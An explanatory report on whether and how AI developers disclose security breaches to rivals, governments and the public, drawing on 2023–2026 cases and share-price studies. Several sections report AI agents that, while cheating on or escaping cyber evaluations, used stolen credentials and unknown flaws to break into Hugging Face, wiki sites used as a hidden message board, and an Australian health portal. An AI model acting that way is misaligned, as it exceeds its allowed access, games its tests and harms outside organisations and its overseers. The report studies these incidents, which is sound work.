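# Disclosure of security breaches among competing AI developers

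## What a breach is and who can be told about it

A breach is unauthorised access to an AI developer's systems, models or secrets by a person, an organisation or an AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions on computers by itself. A developer that suffers a breach has to decide whom to tell, and when. This decision is hardest for frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability, because the firms best able to use a warning are their competitors. States face a similar decision when they learn that an intruder has got into an AI programme at home or abroad. In this report, a "rival" is a company or state that competes with the one holding the information.

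### What an intruder can take

The most valuable target is usually a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains that weights matter so much because they are the end product of everything the developer spent on data, computing power and research. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts the investment behind today's strongest models in the billions. A thief avoids that spending, but running a stolen copy still requires computing power, which RAND priced at less than half a cent for every 750 words or so. It also requires the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, which the weights themselves may reveal. The defender's main advantage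 is that the files run to terabytes, so defenders can watch for large outgoing transfers.

A developer can cancel a stolen password but cannot disable stolen weights, because the thief holds a complete working model on machines the developer does not control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that when a company publishes a model's weights, a hosting site can later take the files down, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep them or post them elsewhere. They expect stolen weights to pose similar risks, possibly with none of the mitigations, because a thief has no reputation or legal standing to protect. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that a thief could strip out the safeguards and distribute the altered model at scale. This limits what disclosure can achieve. A quick warning about stolen credentials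 lets their owner cancel them before anyone uses them, while a warning about stolen weights can help others prepare or block the next theft but cannot recover the copy.

Training methods are harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve models, which are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. Some can be revealed in a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A developer that has lost a method may therefore never learn exactly what it lost, which limits what it can disclose.

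An intruder might also use an unreleased model without copying it. With a working login to a system still under test, the intruder can use its abilities and save its answers for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer can shut off the login but cannot get the answers back. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a more common form of this crime, "LLMJacking", in which attackers hijack a company's paid access to language models and resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day.

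A breach can also expose customer data, in which case much of the harm falls on people outside the company. In November 2025 an attacker got into Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI used, and took a dataset that included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some developers who built on OpenAI's platform, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*.

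### How well developers can keep intruders out

RAND's 2024 study drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, counts 38 distinct routes to the weights, open to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. According to *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, level one stops amateurs, level three stops criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level five is for a developer that a state's hackers have made their priority target. Levels two and four fall in between. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the top level as involving buildings, staff and supply chains as well as software. RAND's experts disagreed, sometimes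 sharply, about what the upper levels would require, so the scale is better read as a common vocabulary than as a measurement.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported security assessments that placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at level three or slightly below. According to ProtoThema, that rating means they can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. The rating comes from two unnamed people, and neither company has published its own. Anthropic accepted that defending against state-backed attackers needs more investment. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the same story, Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work.

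If the ratings are roughly right, they matter for disclosure. Two rivals with similar defences are probably vulnerable to similar attackers, so each would benefit from knowing about a method that worked against the other.

### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems. In 2024, RAND described at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently. The two statements are compatible because RAND was counting leaks. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

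The closest case since then is probably Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 businesses. It discovered an intrusion on 6 October 2026, and a second followed later that month through an outside cloud provider. On 9 November the company said the earlier breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, specify that the incomplete models were unfinished model weights.

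Someone appears to have accessed model weights, but the weights were incomplete and belonged to customers of a service company. Fireworks linked the early October attack to a criminal group, and its investigators described the motive as financial. None of this amounts to the theft of a finished model from a frontier developer, and no such theft appears to have been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. ynet notes that the Financial Times story contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have taken either company's models.

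The public record includes only thefts that somebody detected, confirmed and chose to reveal. Copying leaves the original in place, so a victim may not notice a theft, and a victim that does notice may not disclose it. The record would therefore look much the same whether there had been no thefts or a few well-hidden ones.

### Four ways to come by the news

A developer's position depends a good deal on how it came to know of a breach.

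In the simplest case, an intruder breaks into the developer's own systems. The developer then has the logs and most of the facts, but sharing them could hurt its reputation more than anyone else's.

A developer may instead learn that an intruder has breached a rival. For example, its security staff might trace an attacker and find the rival's credentials on the attacker's server. The rival may not know about the breach. The developer loses little by staying silent and may even gain a competitive advantage, while a private warning could save the rival from a much larger loss.

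The third possibility is that the developer's own staff, or its own AI system, broke into the rival. Disclosing the breach then means confessing to it, which exposes the developer to legal risk. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models, trying to cheat on an evaluation, had used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts other people's models and datasets. Hugging Face is hardly a frontier rival, but a developer whose models broke into one would face the same predicament.

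Finally, the breach may be at a supplier that several competitors share. The supplier sees the whole event, while each customer sees only its own part. After the Fireworks intrusions, Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* linked the damage to Uber, the workplace-software firm Notion and the coding company Cursor, whose marketplace temporarily served a tampered copy of an Anthropic product. These customers may need one another's findings to work out what happened, even if they compete fiercely.

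### What to disclose, and to whom

"Disclosing a breach" can mean revealing that it occurred, how the intruder did it, what the victim lost, or who was responsible. Security specialists call a finding about who was responsible "attribution". These facts rarely become known together. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced the intrusion, identified the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system, and listed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials as exposed. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data and did not yet know whose agent it was. The attribution to OpenAI's models came five days later, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

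Telling rivals how a breach happened affects them differently from telling them what was taken. Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in software that several developers use to run their models, and copies the weights of a half-trained system. If the victim describes the flaw to its rivals, they can fix it the same day and learn almost nothing about the victim's research. If it discloses only the loss, they have nothing to fix, but they learn that an unknown party may hold a model of that class. They might respond by tightening their security or by rushing their next model.

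Publicly describing how an attack worked before a fix exists gives other attackers instructions. To prevent this, the parties can agree to an embargo, which keeps a flaw or breach confidential until a set date so that those affected can fix it first. A victim can also share much of the useful detail without revealing its identity or what the attacker took. For example, another company can use an indicator of compromise, such as a network address or the signature of a malicious file, to search its own systems for the same attacker.

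A developer can disclose a breach to a government, to the public, directly to a rival, or to a sharing centre, a body through which competitors exchange security information (in the United States often called an ISAC, for information sharing and analysis center). A state can also tell a rival state, which companies can seldom do on their own. Each audience can be given all of the facts or only some, so a developer might give its government the full account, its competitors the indicators, and the public one sentence.

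*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting…* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes the channels for sharing news of a breach, which people also tend to conflate. The Forum is an industry body whose members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have voluntarily agreed to exchange some of this information.

Information sharing, as the Forum uses the term, is continuous and runs in several directions. Companies exchange findings and signs of attack before any particular incident, mostly voluntarily, and they stop when they fear that a regulator, a competitor or a court will use what they say against them. Incident reporting starts with a single breach. If the breach crosses a threshold, usually one set by law, the company sends a formal account to an authority by a deadline, and information goes mostly from the company to the authority. Incident response is the work of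 shutting the intruder out and repairing the damage. The developer's own engineers and lawyers lead it, and forensic firms or government agencies help in serious cases.

The Forum argues for keeping these apart because each can undermine the others. If membership of a sharing group brings a duty to report, members will say less in the group. If a reporting deadline assumes that the investigation is already finished, the reports will be wrong. The Fireworks case supports this second point. According to 林, the company's first notice said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, and it had to correct that a month later. The Forum represents companies that a reporting law would bind, so its preference for narrow triggers may reflect their interests. Its scheme also has no separate category for public statements or for warnings between states, which diplomats call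 notifications.

### Five positions

There are five main answers to the question of who should be told about a breach. The first is to tell no rival, because news of a weakness may help competitors and attackers more than it helps anyone's defence. The second is to tell a closed circle of competitors, who can act on technical detail and have agreed to keep it confidential. The third is to tell the developer's government, which can investigate, compare the breach with classified intelligence, and warn others without naming the victim. The fourth is to tell everyone, so that customers, researchers and firms outside any closed circle can protect themselves. The fifth is for a state to warn a rival state, on the view that some breaches endanger both, whichever one was attacked.

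## What AI developers have done after a breach

Developers have tried several of these answers, sometimes more than one for the same breach. The public record runs from early 2023 to late 2026. In the early cases, outsiders gained access to a developer's secrets or models. In most of the known cases since July 2026, a developer's own AI agents got into someone else's systems, so the company with something to disclose was also the one responsible for the breach.

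### Two breaches that reporters revealed

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The breach became public in July 2024, when the New York Times, which was then suing OpenAI over copyright, reported it, citing two unnamed people. The Star-Advertiser ran the same text under the title *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*.

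According to those two people, the executives decided against a public statement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Nor did they think national security was at stake, since they took the hacker to be a private person who, as far as they knew, was not working with any foreign state. OpenAI made this attribution without asking the agencies best placed to check it.

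Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, later argued in a memo to the board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the company fired him for leaking other information and called the dismissal politically motivated. A spokesperson replied that his concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. She added that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

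As the Times reported it, Aschenbrenner objected to OpenAI's weak security, not to its silence about the theft. OpenAI explained who inside the company had been told, but not why it hadn't told law enforcement. As far as anyone knows, competitors learned of the theft from the newspaper, fifteen months after OpenAI's staff did.

Reporters also broke the news of a breach at Anthropic. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks, and offered it only to a limited number of companies for testing. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. According to The Next Web, they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026)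 reported that one of them was an outside contractor.

Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The group had apparently not used the model for cybersecurity work (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026), so the immediate harm may have been small. But Anthropic's statement did not make clear whether the company had known anything before Bloomberg asked. This mattered to the companies with legitimate access and to any rival that used the same supplier. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

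### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case because both companies have described it at length. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face stopped the agents without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI did not know its agents had got in.

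Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by the time it published its notice on 16 July. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the company had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. The notice did not mention that suspicion.

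The main source for the next few days is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and began shutting the test down that day, but they still saw no link to Hugging Face.

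On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up. It told OpenAI that it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI concluded that its models were probably responsible, told Hugging Face so, and made a public statement on 21 July.

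Each company held evidence that the other needed. Once they compared indicators of compromise, they could link the two investigations within a day. Hugging Face's public notice had contained no such indicators. If it had the server name by 16 July and had passed it privately to the main developers, OpenAI might have recognised its own machine several days earlier. But Hugging Face suspected a frontier developer, and a private group of frontier developers would probably have included the culprit, which gives a victim in that position a reason to go to the police first.

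OpenAI (2026) stated on 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was accurate only in a narrow sense, because the alert concerned OpenAI's own network and the company connected it to the Hugging Face breach after Hugging Face had gone public. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports roughly ten days between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation. Going by OpenAI's own dates, the delay was almost entirely due to ignorance rather than concealment, since the company told Hugging Face on the day it found the link.

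Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several chances to find out sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of a server in the research network. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

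The later investigation also found that agents had used strangers' leaked Hugging Face credentials in May, an episode OpenAI considers unrelated. OpenAI's account of those weeks mentions no warning to Hugging Face. The company concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

Outsiders have not checked OpenAI's account of 17 to 20 July. OpenAI invited two independent groups, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine what the agents had done. Their staff spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. The dates for the later period therefore rest on OpenAI's word, though Hugging Face could contradict some of them and apparently has not.

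#### What governments heard

Hugging Face contacted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The Decoder reports that it did so before OpenAI realised its role. The FBI may so have had a complaint about an unknown attacker for several days while OpenAI, the company responsible, was asking Hugging Face about its own data. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear after OpenAI came forward whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, although Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

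OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions Hugging Face, the maker of the affected software, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, but no government agency. OpenAI may still have told one, but no public account gives a date on which it did. Reporting law may not have required it to. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raised the possibility that Europe's rules do not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work in the breach.

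#### What OpenAI held back at first

OpenAI released the details in stages. Its first statement described one of the models only as "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said this was a research prototype never intended for release, and that it had locked the model away. The same day, it disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. It did not name the services but promised to notify their owners directly. The cloud company Modal Labs confirmed to Fortune that an agent had been active on its platform. Hugging Face then clarified that the agent had got into a Modal customer's poorly secured program, not Modal's own infrastructure.

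Forlini compared OpenAI's seven bullet points with the 23 pages that Hugging Face had just published. OpenAI eventually matched that detail. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, it described the agents' secret message board, and three weeks later it published a 37-page report (Fortune, 2026). Even then, it referred to one affected company only as "Organization 1". Some of this caution protected other people, but lawyers also directed part of OpenAI's response, and a company that may face claims has its own reasons to disclose information slowly and carefully.

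### A flaw in a supplier's software

OpenAI used a different order of disclosure for Artifactory, the JFrog product through which its agents had reached the internet. Artifactory stores software packages and passes them on to programmers' machines. OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents then found another, and OpenAI reported that too. It worked with JFrog to reproduce the problems and test the fixes, and did not name the product publicly until 28 July. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to JFrog release notes that credit OpenAI with reporting eight separate flaws.

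This was in effect an embargo, since the supplier heard first and the public heard once a fix existed. The delay kept useful information from attackers, but it also meant that other AI developers running Artifactory could not tell from OpenAI's statement of 21 July whether their own systems were at risk. Even the victim's technical report, published on 27 July, referred only to an unnamed package proxy.

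Customers were in a weaker position after the breaches at Mixpanel and Fireworks than in the Artifactory case, because the supplier held the evidence. A customer had found the flaws in Artifactory and quickly reported them to the supplier, which could fix them.

### What a competitor did with the news

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to discover breaches by its own models. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began searching the records of 141,006 past test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest dated from April.

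The models had been working in, or connecting to, a test environment run by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three victims on 27 July, and it published its account on 30 July without naming them. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by then, and neither had noticed anything. One model had briefly posted malicious code to a public software registry, so Anthropic also gave the registry's operators the indicators they needed to look for traces of the code.

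This is the clearest recorded example of a developer using a competitor's disclosure to find a problem of its own. The disclosure helped by showing that a supposedly sealed test could leak, which did not require much technical detail. On 21 July OpenAI had not yet named the vulnerable software, and Anthropic's problem turned out to have a different cause, a misconfigured environment. Anthropic acted on a public disclosure, though a private message might have had the same effect.

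Anthropic also had something to gain from publishing. In its post, it commends OpenAI for coming forward, lists how its own incidents differed, mostly in ways that flatter Anthropic, and urges other developers to carry out similar reviews. Meta reported in August that one of its models had got into another company's systems after a setup error in a security test, according to NDTV Profit's *'Utterly Unacceptable'*. Google has also disclosed incidents, according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*. Once one company has admitted to an embarrassing failure, its rivals probably risk less by admitting to theirs.

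### The wiki sites and the Australian health portal

OpenAI was slower to disclose some of its other incidents. In spring 2026 its agents took over wiki sites, which anyone can edit, and used them as message boards. The company discussed this publicly on 5 September, after Reuters reported that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German site (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). OpenAI did not immediately answer when Reuters reporter Raphael Satter asked what it had known and why it had waited.

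In its statement, OpenAI argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and that its own practices needed to expand. It promised to share a reporting framework within weeks, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). The missing standard may explain some hesitation about what to publish, but it is a weaker excuse for not telling a site's owner.

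In June an OpenAI agent looking up health spending gained access without permission to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it discovered this in August while reviewing other incidents. By that account, it waited between ten days and six weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month and complained that his government had not been notified sooner.

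OpenAI said the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but no patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister said the data was not especially sensitive and had since become public. The government was still angry, and Albanese raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Officials' emails and text messages showed delays and worry in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

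Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had waited to speak to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said this had been a mistake and that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also accepted that OpenAI should have used more than one channel, so that several parts of the government knew.

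Early notices can be wrong, as Fireworks's was. But a company can publish within days if it separates what it has established from what it is still checking, as Hugging Face had done in July. Hugging Face said it did not yet know whether the intruder had reached customer data, so it had nothing to retract.

### The cases compared

The table lists Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's admission as separate disclosures because different companies made them for different reasons. A disclosure counts as "voluntary" if the company came forward before an outsider exposed the breach, even if the law required the company to disclose it.

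| Breach | Who heard first | How the public learned | Voluntary? | Did competitors hear before the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | Staff and board, April 2023 | New York Times, July 2024 | No | No sign of it |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Unknown | Bloomberg, 21 April | No | No sign of it |
| Hugging Face's systems, July 2026: the victim's notice | Law enforcement, by 16 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | Yes | No sign of it; OpenAI made contact the day after the notice |
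| Hugging Face's systems, July 2026: OpenAI's admission | Hugging Face, 20 July | OpenAI, 21 July | Partly: the victim had already published | Only Hugging Face, as the victim |
| Flaws in JFrog's Artifactory, July 2026 | JFrog, from 6 July | OpenAI named the product on 28 July | Yes | No sign of it |
| Anthropic's three test incidents, from April 2026 | Irregular and the victims, from 27 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Yes, after OpenAI's example | No sign of it |
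| Wiki sites, spring 2026 | Unknown | Reuters, then OpenAI on 5 September | No | No sign of it |
| Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Services Australia, 10 September | The prime minister, later in September | Yes to the victim; the government told the public | No sign of it |

In both cases where outsiders gained access to a developer's own secrets or unreleased model, the public learned of it from reporters. Developers were more forthcoming when their agents had broken into another organisation's systems, although the wiki sites are an exception. This is probably because the other organisation may have its own evidence and needs to repair the damage, which makes silence riskier and harder to justify. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI had logs of the forum theft. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the breaches of most interest to rivals are also the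 easiest to hide from them.

No developer in these cases is known to have warned its competitors before telling the public. This is only weak evidence that none did, because warnings through a confidential arrangement like the Frontier Model Forum's would leave no public trace. Anthropic dates its own review from OpenAI's public statement, which is stronger evidence. If anyone warned Anthropic privately before then, the warning did not prompt a search.

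Breaches that companies have kept secret cannot appear in the table, and the forum theft would be missing if two people had not talked to a reporter. According to Information Age, OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Only a handful of those incidents are publicly known, so the record leaves out most of them.

The record also depends on which developers have searched for breaches. OpenAI appears in most of the cases, which may reflect poor containment, but it has also searched hard. In the week before the Sydney hearing, it said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models help review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if the company had not emailed the agency. A developer that has not searched its old test records could have had just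 as many incidents without knowing of any. Every developer in the table is American, so the table offers no evidence about what a Chinese developer does after a breach or what it tells its government.

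## The case for keeping a breach from rivals

As far as outsiders can tell, AI developers have told competitors about their breaches only when everyone else found out too. Embarrassment probably explains some of this, but there are also serious arguments for silence. Most are reasons to tell nobody, and only a few concern rivals in particular.

### Repair first

Announcing a flaw before fixing it helps other attackers, and even a vague announcement can help them. If a developer says only that an intruder came in through a supplier, other attackers will start targeting its suppliers. The danger is greatest when the flaw gives access to a model's weights.

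*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) accepts part of this argument. "Security by obscurity" means protecting a system by hiding how it works, a practice computer security specialists have debated for decades. Secrecy makes an attacker's job harder because the attacker must first work out how the system is built. But the flaw exists whether or not the system's owner discloses it, and a company that relies mainly on secrecy may feel safer than it is. The objection to relying on secrecy goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military communication system should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it.

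The usual reply to this argument is to disclose under an embargo, as OpenAI did with JFrog. Security specialists call this coordinated disclosure. Under the embargo, the parties can also tell rivals that run the same software, so that those rivals are not left exposed, but then more people know about the flaw and might leak it.

A developer can eventually patch a software flaw, but it cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. The argument for waiting until a breach is fixed therefore justifies hiding the intruder's route until the developer has closed it, but not hiding the fact that someone has a copy of the weights.

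### What a rival could learn

A breach notice can also reveal what a developer has been working on. If it shows that the intruder went straight to one team's files, competitors learn that a well-informed thief considered that team's work valuable.

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) explains that almost any information can count as a trade secret under American law if its owner keeps it secret and the secrecy makes it commercially valuable. For an AI company, this can include research ideas, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that the company is pursuing a particular capability. OpenAI revealed this kind of information when it explained the Hugging Face breach, because competitors learned that it was testing an unreleased model and that the model was good enough to break into another company.

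Small hints could matter because the leading developers are so close together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A clue that saves a competitor several weeks of failed experiments would erase much of that lead. But a competitor only a few months behind will probably discover much of the same information on its own, so most hints lose their value quickly.

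A rival state that learns of a weakness might well try to break in. A rival company would seldom take that risk, but its sales staff could use the news to win over nervous customers.

A breached developer can avoid most of these harms by describing how the intruder got in and leaving out what the intruder took. This is harder if the flaw was in software the developer built for itself, because explaining the flaw may mean explaining the design. Even then, some claims of secrecy deserve suspicion. Hattingh notes that companies have claimed trade-secret protection for cigarette ingredients and workforce diversity data, and that often nobody tests such a claim unless it reaches a court. Hattingh was writing about laws that make developers publish their safety protocols, but a company drafting a breach notice faces the same temptation to claim too much as secret.

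### Watching the intruder

When a breach becomes public, the intruder learns that the victim has noticed. Investigators often want to delay this, because the intruder may have other ways in that they haven't found and could use one to return if they immediately closed the one they know about. By watching for a few days, they can list the accounts and machines under the intruder's control and shut them all off at once. They may also find out what the intruder wants and who is responsible. An intruder who learns of the investigation can delete logs and move to new servers, which makes the victim's indicators of compromise less useful to other companies.

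A rule adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023 gave listed companies four business days to disclose a breach after deciding that it was material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general could postpone the deadline if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A company could not delay disclosure just because it wanted to continue investigating.

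Watching an intruder becomes risky when they are close to a model's weights. A developer can reasonably spend a few days watching someone read old documents. If the same person reaches the servers that hold the weights, the developer has to cut the connection, and the intruder then knows they have been detected anyway.

A confidential warning to a rival alerts the intruder only if the intruder can read it, which is a real possibility. The hacker who stole OpenAI's secrets in 2023 was inside the company's messaging systems, and a victim that warns five competitors is writing to five more companies whose messages the same attacker might be reading. The rival could also be responsible for the breach, as OpenAI was at Hugging Face, although in that case an early warning might have stopped the agents sooner.

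### Lawsuits, regulators and customers

Companies also stay silent because disclosure can lead to lawsuits and investigations. The main current example is the investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026 (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*) and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks later (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

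The FTC's demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. According to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. People at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could result in significant costs and changes to the design of its models. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have publicly accused either company of breaking the law, or to have closed the investigation.

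The FTC investigation is weaker evidence for silence than it first seems. According to Walker, it began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, so that disclosure cannot have started it, although it may have widened it. The incidents that drew public scrutiny also involved companies' own models hacking other people's websites, which is different from a developer losing research files to a hacker. A developer that lost customer data might still interest the FTC. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the agency has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable care of such data.

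OpenAI has been taken to court both after disclosing a breach and after staying silent. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against the company, citing press reports of potential security incidents, some of them previously undisclosed. The next day, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which the company had disclosed.

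A private warning to a competitor attracts less attention than a public statement, but it still creates a document that a regulator could probably obtain by demanding records of security incidents. A company's lawyers may advise against sending the warning for that reason.

### What share prices show

Economists have tried to measure the cost of disclosure with event studies. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved over a few days without the disclosure, and attribute any difference from the actual movement to it.

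Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) studied how share prices reacted to newspaper reports of breaches at listed American companies. They found only limited evidence of a fall overall. Shares fell clearly when an intruder had gained access to confidential data, but did not react significantly otherwise. A 2004 study also found that breached companies lost value, and that shares in security vendors rose by an average of 1.36% in the two days after another company announced a breach.

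Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, used news headlines from 2012 to 2022 and found an average fall in share price of about 0.89%. The fall was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for two problems: news of a breach makes share prices more volatile, and breached companies tend to resemble one another, so their shares move together. Data breaches still stood out, with an average loss of 1.3%, or about $1.9 billion. A meta-analysis of 63 earlier studies, covering 20,936 announcements, did find a significant fall overall, so the average effect is probably real but small.

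Event studies can miss part of the cost of a breach. *The Shareholder Perspective on Security Breaches* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), which covers breaches from 2005 to 2017, reports that shares typically fell before the announcement and rose after it, which suggests that the news had leaked. Some companies also publish good news on the same day as a breach notice, which offsets the small fall in price, according to IAPP's *Do data breaches hurt the bottom line?*. Customers may take longer to react than investors. Maréchal and colleagues cite research by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, who found that breached banks lost deposits and other breached companies lost sales. Shares in the breached companies fell by 3.5% over a year.

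### Breaches that companies withheld

A larger problem with most of these studies is that companies choose which breaches to announce. If they disclose mild breaches and hide severe ones, a study of announced breaches will find that breaches cost little, no matter how much the hidden ones cost.

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne tested this by comparing attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld. They summarise the work in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Their sample contained 276 attacks on 156 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider revealed it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. This gave them 47 withheld attacks and 143 disclosed ones. Companies described the remaining 86 as immaterial or did not respond to reports of them.

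After a company disclosed an attack itself, its shares fell by an average of 0.3% in three days and 0.72% in a month. After an outsider exposed an attack that a company had withheld, the shares fell by 1.5% and 3.56%. The withheld attacks seem to have been more damaging. Where companies later estimated the damage, it averaged 1.81% of their market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones, although only 32 estimates were available. Investors may also have punished the concealment. After allowing for the reported damage, withholding an attack was associated with a further fall of about 2.3%, again in a small sample.

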